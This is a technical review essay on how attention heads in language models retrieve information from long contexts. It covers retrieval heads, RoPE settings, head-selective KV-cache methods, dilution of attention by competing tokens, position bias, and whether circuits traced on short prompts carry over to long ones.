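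The later jump is hard to interpret. At its peak, 44% of the model's 1,024 heads passed the test, yet fewer than a tenth do in the released model, and Bayram doesn't explain the difference. A later stage of training may have reduced the number, or the extra heads may never have been retrieval heads, because his simpler score doesn't test for copying. Disabling the extra heads at a late checkpoint would show whether the model used them. The series also covers only one training run, and the count dips suddenly to 112 heads once partway through.

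OLMo-2's developers trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens, without a long-context phase, but disabling its retrieval heads still destroyed its ability to find a passphrase.

Bayram also tested whether RoPE could prevent retrieval heads from forming. Developers often extend a model's context by raising the RoPE base, the constant that sets how slowly the slowest pairs of dimensions rotate. If a high base hindered their formation, models with a higher base should have fewer retrieval heads. The table shows the range of his counts over three sets of test inputs.

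| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 33–42 | 1,024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47–50 | 1,024 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 81–87 | 1,024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 58–63 | 784 |

The model with the lowest base has the fewest retrieval heads, so a high base doesn't stop them from forming. Bayram in places makes the stronger claim that the number rises with the base. But Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 have the same base, and their counts differ by more than 30, a larger gap than between the two Llama models. All four models also differ in training data, tokenizer or architecture. Some of the test inputs were 8,192 tokens long, twice Llama 2's limit, which may have lowered its count.

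### Adjusting position settings head by head

A more direct way to find out what a model lacks at long range is to leave its weights alone and change only how it handles position. YaRN, a widely used method for extending context, rescales the RoPE frequencies by the same rule in every head. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, instead let each head learn its own frequencies, or each group of heads where several share their keys. Each head also learns a factor that multiplies its attention scores and can grow with the input length *L*:

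$$\lambda_h(L)=\frac{1}{\tau_h}\left[\ln\left(1+\frac{\max(L,L_0)}{L_0}\right)\right]^{\gamma_h}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the length the model originally handled, $\tau_h$ sets the overall sharpness of head *h*, and $\gamma_h$ determines how fast the factor grows. In one of the paper's models, two heads learned $\gamma_h$ values of 0.371 and 0.019. If $L_0$ is 8K, going from 8K to 64K would increase the factor by about 53% for the first head and 2% for the second. Unlike a head that averages over the whole text, a head that has to find one token needs this growth to offset competition from the additional tokens.

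Wang and colleagues trained only the position settings of Llama 3 8B, which was built for 8K tokens, on 100 samples from books. At 64K tokens, the model scored 51.9 on RULER, compared with 12.8 under YaRN. At 8K, it scored 82.1, close to the original model's 82.4. The unchanged attention matrices could therefore support much retrieval at eight times the original length once the position settings suited that length. Training some of the model's weights as well raised the 64K score to 69.1, so the position settings were not the only limitation.

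To find out which heads mattered, they took a much smaller model with 135 million parameters, reset the new settings of one head at a time to their starting values, and measured how much worse the model predicted long texts. The effect was negligible for most heads but clear for a few. When they reset only the frequencies, predictions worsened most for the head with the highest retrieval score.

Even that effect was small compared with AdaRoPE's total advantage over YaRN, so the improvement depended on many heads together. Testing one head at a time can also understate each one's importance, as Bayram's single-head experiments showed. The top retrieval head had learned to emphasise middle and fairly fast frequencies, which fits poorly with masking experiments in larger models, where retrieval depended on the slowest ones. The small model may work differently, or fast frequencies may help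 a head that already has the slow ones.

### Efficient inference as a large-scale test

Wu and colleagues suggested saving memory by keeping the full KV cache only for retrieval heads, which make up about 5% of all attention heads. Several methods now do something similar. They also test whether retrieval heads are enough for long-range retrieval when the other heads can no longer attend to distant text, which ablation can't test.

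Xiao, Tang and colleagues introduced DuoAttention, one of the best-known methods, in 2024. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives each set of keys and values an adjustable gate. The gate mixes the outputs of full attention and attention restricted to the first few tokens and a few hundred recent ones. Training on long texts with planted passkeys then pushes every gate towards restricted attention unless this changes the model's output. The method classifies heads whose gates still favour full attention as retrieval heads. It kept the full cache for 25% of heads in Llama 2 7B and 50% in a long-context version of Llama 3 8B, with little loss of accuracy.

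These shares are far above 5%, partly because of how newer models store keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group of four heads shares the same keys and values, so keeping the cache for one head means keeping it for the whole group. Bayram found 51 retrieval heads in this model, spread over 35 of its 256 groups. A method that kept the cache for only those heads would need 14% of it, although they make up only 5% of the heads.

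In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe RTPurbo, which selects heads more simply. They insert the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measure each head's attention from the later copy to the earlier one. In Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, they keep the 210 highest-scoring heads out of 1,536, which they round to 15%. The remaining heads attend only to the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192. The test includes no question, so the score would also favour induction heads that match repeated text.

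During generation, the retrieval heads don't read the whole cache either. A small 16-dimensional learned index estimates which tokens matter, and each head reads enough of them to cover 90% of the estimated attention. The number of tokens needed varies widely between heads. To cover 90% of its actual attention, one head needed 55 tokens in a 32K text and 42 in a 128K text, while another needed 13,836 and 39,614. RTPurbo also retrains the whole model for about 600 steps so that its outputs match the original model's.

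The table compares it with RazorAttention, an older method that needs no retraining. Zhou and colleagues set RazorAttention to keep the same share of heads. MuSiQue, a LongBench task, requires combining facts from several passages.

| Test | Full attention | RazorAttention | RTPurbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench average | 53.8 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue | 38.3 | 29.2 | 35.3 |
| RULER average, 32K | 89.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
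| RULER average, 64K | 86.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| RULER variable tracking, 64K | 96.8 | 91.5 | 94.6 |

The averages barely change, even without retraining, so a small fixed set of heads can do nearly all the long-range retrieval that these tests require. This also counts against the claim by Lin and colleagues that fixed lists miss most of the heads a model uses from one token to the next. The losses are concentrated in tasks that require linking several facts. RTPurbo recovers some of these losses, but its retraining may have taught the selected heads to do work that other heads did before.

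Reducing the share of retrieval heads from 15% to 10% hurt performance more on exam questions than on finding needles. Accuracy on the maths section of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 88.2% to 79.3%, while the score on a RULER task with several needles fell only from 98.8 to 97.4. The exam prompts were under 300 tokens long, but the model wrote about 10,000 tokens of reasoning on average. By the end, its earlier steps, and often the question, lay outside the 8,192-token window of most heads. A short prompt can thus become a long context as the model reasons, and a circuit traced at the first token of the answer would not show this.

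RTPurbo can't show what the retrieval heads do at short range. Its window is 8,192 tokens, so every head can see all of the short prompts researchers usually use to trace circuits, and heads outside the selected set may be retrieving freely from them. DuoAttention's much smaller window makes it a stricter test, which may be another reason it has to keep more heads.

### Sliding windows and recurrent layers

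Some models restrict attention by design. In a sliding-window layer, every head can attend only to recent tokens. A recurrent layer, such as a linear-attention or state-space layer, keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. It therefore has to store a fact before the input shows whether that fact will be needed, while a head with full attention can retrieve the fact from earlier tokens when the question appears.

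In 2024, Wu and colleagues knew of no linear-attention or state-space model that passed the needle-in-a-haystack test, and they suggested that full attention might be essential. They pointed out that the first version of Mistral 7B, which used a sliding window, failed the test, while the second, which used full attention, passed. The second version also had a higher RoPE base and a longer context, so the sliding window may not have been the only cause of the first version's failure.

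Purely recurrent models have since improved on the easiest tests. RWKV-7, released in 2025, could reliably recall a passkey from more than 10,000 tokens of filler in its developers' tests. This is still well short of the best attention-based models, and a passkey is among the easiest things to store in advance because it stands out from the filler.

Models that mix the two kinds of layer do much better. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, uses attention in only one layer out of eight and passed needle tests at up to 256K tokens. In the models from Preferred Networks, three quarters of the layers have a sliding window of 512 tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter version with the widest heads averaged 58.5 on RULER across lengths up to 256K, although its score fell at the longest lengths. So retrieval needs full attention in only a minority of layers.

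The position of the full-attention layers could matter when a developer converts an existing model. Zhou and colleagues found the retrieval heads of their two Qwen3 models almost entirely in the second half of the layers. Replacing whole layers at regular intervals would remove many of these heads while keeping full attention in early layers that hardly use it. In a model trained with mixed layers from the start, retrieval heads can form wherever full attention is available.

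In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), Bick, Xing and Gu found that transformers and state-space models retrieve in the same two steps. A "gather" head condenses a passage, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into the vector of a single token. An "aggregate" head then collects these vectors at the position where the model answers. Both kinds of model concentrate this work in a few heads, but state-space models spread their attention more smoothly and so pick out the relevant tokens less sharply. Replacing just one of these heads in a pure state-space model with an attention head considerably improved retrieval. In models with both attention and state-space layers, the attention layers took on the aggregate step.

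They also found that retrieval can be essential in a short prompt. After they removed some layers from Llama 3.1 8B, disabling a single gather or aggregate head cut its accuracy on MMLU from 66% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The model still contained the knowledge to answer, but it could no longer connect the right answer with its letter. Wu and colleagues had found that masking retrieval heads in Mistral 7B hardly affected direct answers to the same kind of question. Wu and colleagues' copying score may have missed the heads that match answers to letters, and the pruned Llama probably had fewer heads left that could take over.

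## Why retrieval fails: competition for attention and position effects

A retrieval head can lose a fact in a long input even if nothing about the head has changed. Suppose the evidence is a single token whose attention score exceeds the score of each of *N* other tokens by *d*. The softmax then gives the evidence a weight of

$$a=\frac{1}{1+Ne^{-d}}.$$

With *d* = 8, the weight is 0.97 when *N* is 100 and 0.09 when *N* is 32,000. The evidence outscores every other token by the same margin at both lengths, but in the long input most of the head's attention goes to other tokens. The weight falls to one half at about 3,000 tokens. Keeping it at 0.97 with 32,000 tokens would require raising *d* to about 13.8.

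In real text, some tokens have attention scores much closer to the evidence's than others. If token *j* scores $d_j$ below the evidence, the term $Ne^{-d}$ becomes the sum of $e^{-d_j}$ over all the other tokens. A token that scores 1 below the evidence adds as much to this sum as about 1,100 tokens that score 8 below it, so one sentence that resembles the evidence can draw more attention away from it than pages of unrelated text.

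This could make the third reading true, since a circuit traced on a 100-token prompt would include a head that fails at 32,000 tokens. The formula does not include distance, so moving the evidence further back does not change the result as long as *N* and *d* stay the same.

Only measurement can show whether *d* stays the same. Zhou and colleagues measured heads for RTPurbo and found that one stayed equally focused from 32K to 128K tokens, while another spread its attention over nearly three times as many tokens. A low weight does not necessarily produce a wrong answer, because the values of thousands of unrelated tokens may largely cancel when the head averages them, though the values of a few rival answers would not.

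### The first few related passages

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the length of a prompt fixed and varied how much of it resembled the evidence. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer, or several for questions that combine facts, plus enough filler to reach a set length between 4K and 128K tokens. Some of the filler was related but unhelpful passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia for the question, and GPT-4o-mini screened out any that contained the answer. The rest was either a repeated line about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. They shuffled all the passages and used 200 questions per setting.

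In Llama 3.1 8B at 128K tokens, replacing the first 10% of the filler with related passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. A steady decline would give 10%. Accuracy was 87.0% with only the repeated line as filler, 72.5% when related passages made up 10% of the filler, and 62.0% when they made up all of it. Gao and colleagues report the same 58% share for Qwen2.5-7B. At 4K tokens, the first 10% did not lower Llama's accuracy, and filler made up entirely of related passages lowered it by only 6.5 points.

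Their explanation extends the dilution formula. If *p* is the related passages' share of the filler, the weight on the passage with the answer is

$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}.$$

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are amounts added to the softmax total, measured relative to the evidence. The filler would add *a* if all of it were harmless and *b* if all of it were related to the question. The question and instructions add *c*. Because *b* is much larger than *a*, the weight falls as *p* rises. The curve is convex, dropping steeply and then flattening, because once related passages make up most of the total, adding more of them changes it by a smaller proportion.

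To check that *b* is larger, they used 50 prompts to select the 1% to 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's heads with the highest attention scores from the question to the answer passage, then measured the scores on 150 other prompts. The answer passage outscored the repeated filler by 7 to 10 but related passages by only 2 to 3. The average difference between the two gaps was 5.83, so a related token adds as much to the softmax total as about 340 filler tokens. If there were a tenth as many related tokens as filler tokens, they would supply 97% of the competition.

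Gao and colleagues define *a* and *b* as if the evidence were one token, but their passages are 100 to 150 tokens long. Dividing both by 125 corrects this and leaves the curve convex. With 128,000 filler tokens, gaps of 8.5 and 2.5, and *c* set to zero, the weight on the answer passage is then 0.83 when all the filler is harmless, 0.10 when 10% of it is related passages, and 0.01 when all of it is. By this estimate, 89% of the fall in attention comes as the share of related passages rises from zero to 10%, compared with 58% of the fall in accuracy. A closer match would be surprising, because the gaps are averages over whole passages, while a few high-scoring tokens can dominate a softmax, and because accuracy need not fall in proportion to attention.

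If dilution were the whole problem, sharpening attention should help. But when Gao and colleagues divided all the attention scores by 0.9, which widens every gap between scores by 11%, accuracy fell. They point out that the model had learned to work without this sharpening. DySCO and AdaRoPE adjust attention more selectively and did improve results on long inputs, so the drop in accuracy is stronger evidence against uniform sharpening than against dilution as an explanation.

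In their full results, accuracy also varies a lot with the model and the question. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4K and 128K tokens, with one kind of filler at a time.

| Model and questions | Repeated line | Random passages | Related passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 89.0 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 82.5 | 82.5 → 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 86.5 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 49.0 | 67.0 → 48.0 |
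| Llama 3.2 1B, Natural Questions | 76.0 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 30.5 | 57.5 → 23.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HotpotQA | 64.5 → 51.0 | 53.5 → 26.0 | 43.0 → 18.0 |

In the first row, added length barely lowers the score when the filler is unrelated to the question, but lowers it a lot when the filler is related. The other rows follow this pattern less closely. The smaller model loses 20 points when the filler is a repeated line about grass and sky, and on HotpotQA at 128K, random passages hurt the larger model as much as related ones.

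### Rival statements and attention mass

In a November 2026 paper, Liu attributes most of the loss in retrieval to competition. Liu recorded attention and accuracy in the same runs, using five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an evidence sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended with the start of the same sentence, which the model had to complete. Liu compared a short prompt containing only these two parts with longer ones that added neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements of the same form as the evidence.

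Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Liu tested most fully at long range, scored 0.96 to 1.00 at every length from 8K to 32K tokens. When statements of the same form as the evidence replaced the filler, accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21. By the dilution formula, a head would need a score gap of about 10.4 to keep half its attention on one token among 32,000, so either the relevant heads in this small model must separate the evidence from neutral text very sharply, or the model must work despite considerable dilution.

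The competing statements named objects drawn at random from a list of 51 nouns, so some of them gave the river a different code. These conflicting statements caused nearly all the loss of accuracy, and statements about other objects had little effect. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across the five models was 0.97 to 1.00 with no conflicting statement and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one.

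But when a prompt gives the river two codes and doesn't mark either as the true one, even a model with flawless retrieval could only guess. At 32K tokens the average prompt contained about 50 rivals, and a guess among them would succeed about 2% of the time. The low accuracy shows that the models couldn't resolve a contradiction, not that they failed to find what the prompt said about the river. Gao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that competition harms retrieval, because their questions still had one supported answer. Liu's data also can't isolate the effect of many statements about other objects in a long prompt, since every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

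Liu measured attention in the eight heads of each model that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt. In the longer prompts, the logarithm of these heads' attention mass on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much probability the correct answer lost, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. These figures come from 126,473 trials at 512 to 2,048 tokens. In the two models tested at 8K to 32K tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance and length 2% to 3%. Length was unlikely to explain more, because it varied only fourfold in each range and neutral text did so little harm at any length.

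Liu picked the heads on the short prompt, which was only a few dozen tokens long and contained no competing text, yet their attention tracked failures in prompts a thousand times longer. A researcher studying only the short prompt would have found heads that were still relevant at 32K, but couldn't have seen how much attention they would lose to competing text. With that text present, their average attention mass on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until the mass dropped to about 0.35, so the decline wasn't visible in the model's answers at first.

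This fits the third reading well, but the evidence is correlational and comes from small models. Liu never changed the attention to see whether the answer changed too. A rival statement both draws attention away and makes the question ambiguous, which would produce a correlation even if attention were not the cause. Among prompts without a rival, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Liu also did not select a second set of heads on long prompts, which might have predicted the failures better.

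### Does length hurt without competition?

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, by Du and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using a different intervention. The researchers put a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens in between, and then blocked all attention to those tokens. The softmax total included the same tokens as in a short prompt, so dilution was impossible and the only remaining difference was position.

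Accuracy still fell with 30,000 blocked tokens. Llama 3.1 8B went from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU's exam questions, from 86.1% to 66.5% on the GSM8K maths problems, and from 97% to 47% on adding up three variables from a list of 50. Mistral 7B lost between 8 and 34 points on the same tasks and a coding test. In another experiment, the researchers put blank spaces, which the models could attend to, before the problem, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Spaces between the problem and the question affected GPT-4o much less. It lost 7 points on GSM8K, 1 on MMLU and none on the addition task.

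The "perfect retrieval" in the title refers to a separate run in which the models had to recite the problem. At 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without an error, although its accuracy at solving them had dropped by 24 points. Reciting a problem is easier than retrieving what is needed to solve it, because an induction head can continue a copy once it has begun, while solving requires looking up particular facts in whatever order the solution needs them. The recitation test therefore doesn't show that the model retrieved perfectly while solving.

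Mistral's GSM8K accuracy with 26,250 tokens of essays in the input rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when the model first recited the problem and then solved it in a new, short prompt. The model could evidently extract the information from the long input, but the long input made it worse at using it.

Liu objects that blocking attention itself hurts performance. Training never includes an empty gap of 30,000 positions. At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96% to 99% of prompts when it could attend to the neutral filler, but in only 48% to 54% when Liu blocked attention to the same filler. For retrieving a single fact, then, the drop caused by blocking is clearly not an effect of length. Blank spaces aren't a neutral baseline either. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces.

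The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu reproduced the losses on MMLU with blocked tokens, did not test MMLU with visible neutral text beyond 4K, and accepts that length may hurt reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's results with the repeated line are consistent with this. It lost 2 points on Natural Questions and 16.5 on the multi-passage questions of HotpotQA. Neutral text seems to lower scores slightly when the model needs one fact and more when it has to combine several.

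Competition alone does not easily explain the results of Gao and colleagues' own filtering experiments. In one, they started with 131K-token prompts in which 80% of the filler was related to the question and 20% was random, and removed only related passages. In the other, they started with 20% related and 80% random filler, and removed only random passages. As the prompts shrank to 47K tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both. Removing related passages did better only at 27K tokens, when almost no related passages were left.

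The formula predicts a large difference between these procedures if random passages compete weakly. Removing related passages cut related text from about 102,000 tokens to 20,000, which should have raised the weight on the answer about fivefold. Removing random passages left 26,000 tokens of related text throughout, so the weight should hardly have changed. In a further test, performance improved similarly as prompts got shorter, whether related passages made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the filler. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from shorter inputs. Random passages may compete more than the formula assumes, as they seem to on HotpotQA. Trimming the prompt may also have helped simply by moving it away from the models' length limits, since 131K tokens is about the longest input either accepts.

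### The causal mask and the neglected middle

The softmax formula ignores order, so competition for attention doesn't explain why information in the middle of an input is harder to use than information at the ends. One explanation starts from the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that named retrieval heads, showed in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* how this mask favours early tokens in deep models.

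If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the third token contains equal thirds of all three after one layer. The second layer averages the three positions again, but the second position is now half first token, and the third is one-third first token. The third token's content therefore comes 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. The first token's share grows with each further layer, and Wu and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% in a deep enough stack of attention layers. RoPE can partly offset this when it makes attention fade with distance.

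On its own, this predicts an advantage for the beginning and none for the end. Their proof leaves out the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward unchanged. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, adds it. Without the residual stream, the influence of a token at position *x*, as a fraction of the input's length, on the final token after *H* layers of even attention is

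$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With three layers, this is 10.6 at 1% of the way through the text, 0.24 halfway through and 0.006 at 90%. The residual stream then adds a spike at the last token, which gives a U shape. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine the causal mask, the residual stream and position encoding, and also obtain profiles that are often U-shaped.

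Chowdhury found this U shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. He measured how strongly a small change to each input token's vector affected the last token's final vector, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. The ranking of positions was almost identical with and without RoPE, so RoPE can't be the cause in an untrained model. The U shape remained after training, and the ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

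These measurements describe how much an average token matters. Retrieval depends on whether a head can pick out one particular token, and heads learn queries and keys for this during training. Chowdhury says the measure doesn't directly capture retrieval accuracy. His "factorial dead zone" in the middle applies only to paths that pass through attention in every layer. For 24 layers, the factorial would make the middle weaker by more than 20 orders of magnitude. The measured ratio is 100, and the residual stream accounts for the difference.

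Behavioural evidence also suggests that the causal mask does not fully explain position effects. Nearly all current language models have a causal mask and a residual stream, yet the 18 models Chroma tested showed no notable effect of position on a needle task. Training data may account for some of the differences between models. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained to match items with labels, the U-shaped curve appeared only when the answers in the training data were concentrated at the beginning and end. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025) likewise attributes the curve to a mixture of tasks, some requiring information from much earlier in the text and others from the most recent text. If so, the architecture creates a tendency toward position effects that training can strengthen or overcome.

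### RoPE at long range

RoPE gives distance a more direct role because its rotations can change the gap *d* itself. Under Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair of dimensions turns more than 5,000 times over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. A key that outscores another at one distance could therefore score lower at a different distance, even if neither token's content changes.

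*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that a head's ability to favour similar tokens over random ones fades with distance, and derives a minimum RoPE base for each context length. If the base is too low, a model can still predict text well while losing the ability to retrieve from far back. Raising the base helps a head tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart, according to Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. They prove that as the context grows, the chance that moving two keys reverses their order approaches 50%, and so does the chance that a head favours a distant position over a near one.

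The 50% follows from a simple model in which the slow pairs give the right key a steady lead over a distractor, while the fast pairs add effectively random noise as the distance varies. If the lead is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the distractor outscores the right key at about 2% of distances. This rises to 31% if the lead is half the standard deviation, and to 50% if there is no lead. In a longer context, more pairs rotate far enough to count as noise, so fewer provide the lead.

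How soon this matters depends on how a trained head distributes its weight between fast and slow pairs. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, September 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier proof, drops the assumption that the pairs contribute in a regular way and uses queries and keys recorded from real models. It distinguishes two failures. In semantic reversal, a change of position alone makes a head prefer the wrong key. In positional insensitivity, the score changes so little from one token to the next that the head can't tell neighbours apart. Stronger fast pairs make the first failure more likely and the second less likely. Given the gap between two keys and a tolerance for each failure, the paper derives a length beyond which at least one failure must occur. That limit applies to one comparison in one head under specific conditions, so it doesn't set a maximum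 length for a model.

The researchers ranked 49 task settings by how susceptible Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were to each failure. The models tended to be more susceptible to semantic reversal on reasoning tasks and to positional insensitivity on tasks with several similar needles. The second result would fit Yi-34B's tendency on RULER to return a value close to the right one. The rankings are relative, and the researchers calculated them by varying the distance between recorded queries and keys, without running the models on the altered inputs.

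Wu, Du and Peng then strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads, depending on the ranking. Accuracy rose by up to 20 points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama. For each task, they tried several strengths and reported the best result, choosing it on the same examples used to measure accuracy, so some of the improvement is probably luck. Even with this selection, about a third of the settings showed no gain.

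The proofs establish that RoPE can make a head unreliable at a distance, but Liu's neutral prompts show that this need not happen within 32K tokens, even in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The masking experiments on OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 suggest that trained retrieval heads avoid much of the problem by relying on slowly rotating pairs. Inputs longer than those a model was trained on may expose another weakness. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* finds that queries and keys normally form tight, separate clusters, which lets a head direct its attention to a sink token when it has nothing to retrieve, and that these longer inputs disrupt the arrangement.

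Dilution and RoPE would affect the gap *d* differently. To test this, a researcher could place the same fact at several distances in neutral text of fixed length and measure *d*, the amount by which a retrieval head's score for the fact exceeds its scores for the rest of the text. If the gap stays constant while accuracy holds, and lengthening the text lowers only the fact's attention weight, dilution is the better explanation for later failures. If the gap shrinks or changes sign with distance, the head has become less reliable, and removing distractors would not fully fix it.

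## Comparing circuits across short and long prompts

A researcher can test whether a circuit traced on a 15-token sentence holds for longer prompts by running the same circuit on them, or by tracing a new circuit on them and comparing the two. Several groups have used one of these methods since 2024, but their prompts mostly differed in length by a sentence or less. The clearest changes in mechanism appeared when researchers gave the model more items to choose between.

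### One more sentence

GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification should fail when both names are repeated, because it works by suppressing whichever name has occurred twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted "Mary was happy" into the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", then made a second version that also included "Mary sat on a bench". The prompt grows from about 14 tokens to 18 and then 24. The table shows the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the incorrect one.

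| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit alone | Newly traced circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On prompts with three mentions of "Mary", the original circuit did far better than the whole model, so it no longer explained the model well.

The testing method caused the excess. To run a circuit alone, researchers mean-ablate every connection outside it. The duplicate-token heads in the original circuit receive input only from the second "John", so the ablation removed the information that "Mary" was also repeated. As a result, the circuit suppressed "John" every time. One S-inhibition head divided its attention about evenly between the two repeated names in the intact model, but favoured "John" by more than two to one in the isolated circuit.

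When Nainani and colleagues traced new circuits on the longer prompts, they found the same 26 heads but more connections. The original circuit had 110 connections, and the two new ones had 10 and 20 more, all starting from the extra mentions of "Mary".

The same problem could mislead anyone who runs a short-prompt circuit on a long prompt. Mean ablation would replace much of the competing text's influence with an average, so the circuit could succeed where that text makes the whole model fail. A high score for the isolated circuit would mean little unless the intact model scored about the same.

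### More digits

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares addition problems of different lengths in Gemma 2 2B. It covers 64 kinds of problem, from one digit plus one digit to eight digits plus eight. Sun scores each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections, as the paper defines them, by how much performance changes when that connection is ablated, rather than sorting connections into those inside and outside a circuit. Sun then compares the scores for different kinds of problem, two sets at a time, by rank correlation.

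Linking the kinds of addition problem whose correlation was at least 0.6 produced about five groups. The groups depended on which number was longer, whether the two were equal or nearly equal in length, and whether the second had only one digit. The model relied on its connections differently when the longer number came first, even though order does not affect a sum. In some cases, swapping the lengths changed its accuracy by more than 20 points.

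Sun found something similar in phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, with logical expressions of one to nine words. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value can't change the correct answer, but it changed the scores for the model's connections and lowered the model's accuracy by 40%.

Sun argues that a model with a finite number of components can't have a separate method for every input length, so a model that switches methods as inputs grow must fail beyond some length. This argument is sound, but using the same method at every length is at best necessary for handling longer inputs, not sufficient. A model can use one circuit at every length and still fail on long inputs because competing tokens take attention away from the evidence.

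The experiments also show only a correlation between unstable circuits and lower accuracy. Longer prompts contained harder sums, with more digits to carry, but did not require the model to search further back. The longest prompt was only about a hundred tokens, including the three worked examples that Sun put in each one.

### Pooling positions

Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection one score for the whole prompt by adding up its effects at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. A connection that helps at one position and does harm at another can score near zero, and a connection with a tiny effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

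On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, correcting for either of the two errors replaced about 17% of the connections in the top 1%. Repeating the same method on different samples of prompts replaced only about 4%.

Both errors should get worse as prompts get longer. Suppose one connection changes the logit difference by 2, but only where the model writes the answer, and another changes it by 0.001 at every position. In a 15-token prompt, the second connection scores 0.015 and looks negligible. In a 30,000-token prompt, it scores 30, fifteen times as much as the first. Such a method would miss a retrieval head that acts at only a few positions in a long document.

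Haklay and colleagues score each connection separately at each position, including the links a head makes between two positions. To combine prompts of different lengths, they divide each one into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels. The resulting circuits matched the full model's behaviour with far fewer connections than circuits found by pooling positions.

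Haklay and colleagues used only short prompts, but their spans could in principle make short and long prompts comparable, since ten tokens of filler and ten thousand could count as the same span. However, their method still adds up the effects within a span, so a very long filler span would bring back both errors. Every prompt must also contain the same spans in the same order, so a researcher cannot combine prompts where the distractor comes before the evidence with prompts where it comes after.

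### Different circuits for one task

Even prompts of the same length can produce different circuits. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) generated 3,000 prompts for the indirect object task, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by which name came first. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma 2 2B neither factor separated them cleanly.

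One name-mover head in GPT-2 small belongs to both groups but responds to different information in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the name mover attends to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

Nainani and colleagues found that the same model used the same heads when they changed the prompt, which is compatible with the result from Franco and colleagues. When Franco and colleagues compared circuits only by their heads or connections, the groups were less distinct than when they also compared the signals each connection carried. So changing the prompt can leave the heads the same but change what they respond to. Likewise, the finding that a model needs the same retrieval heads at 8K and 128K tokens doesn't show that those heads find the evidence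 in the same way at both lengths.

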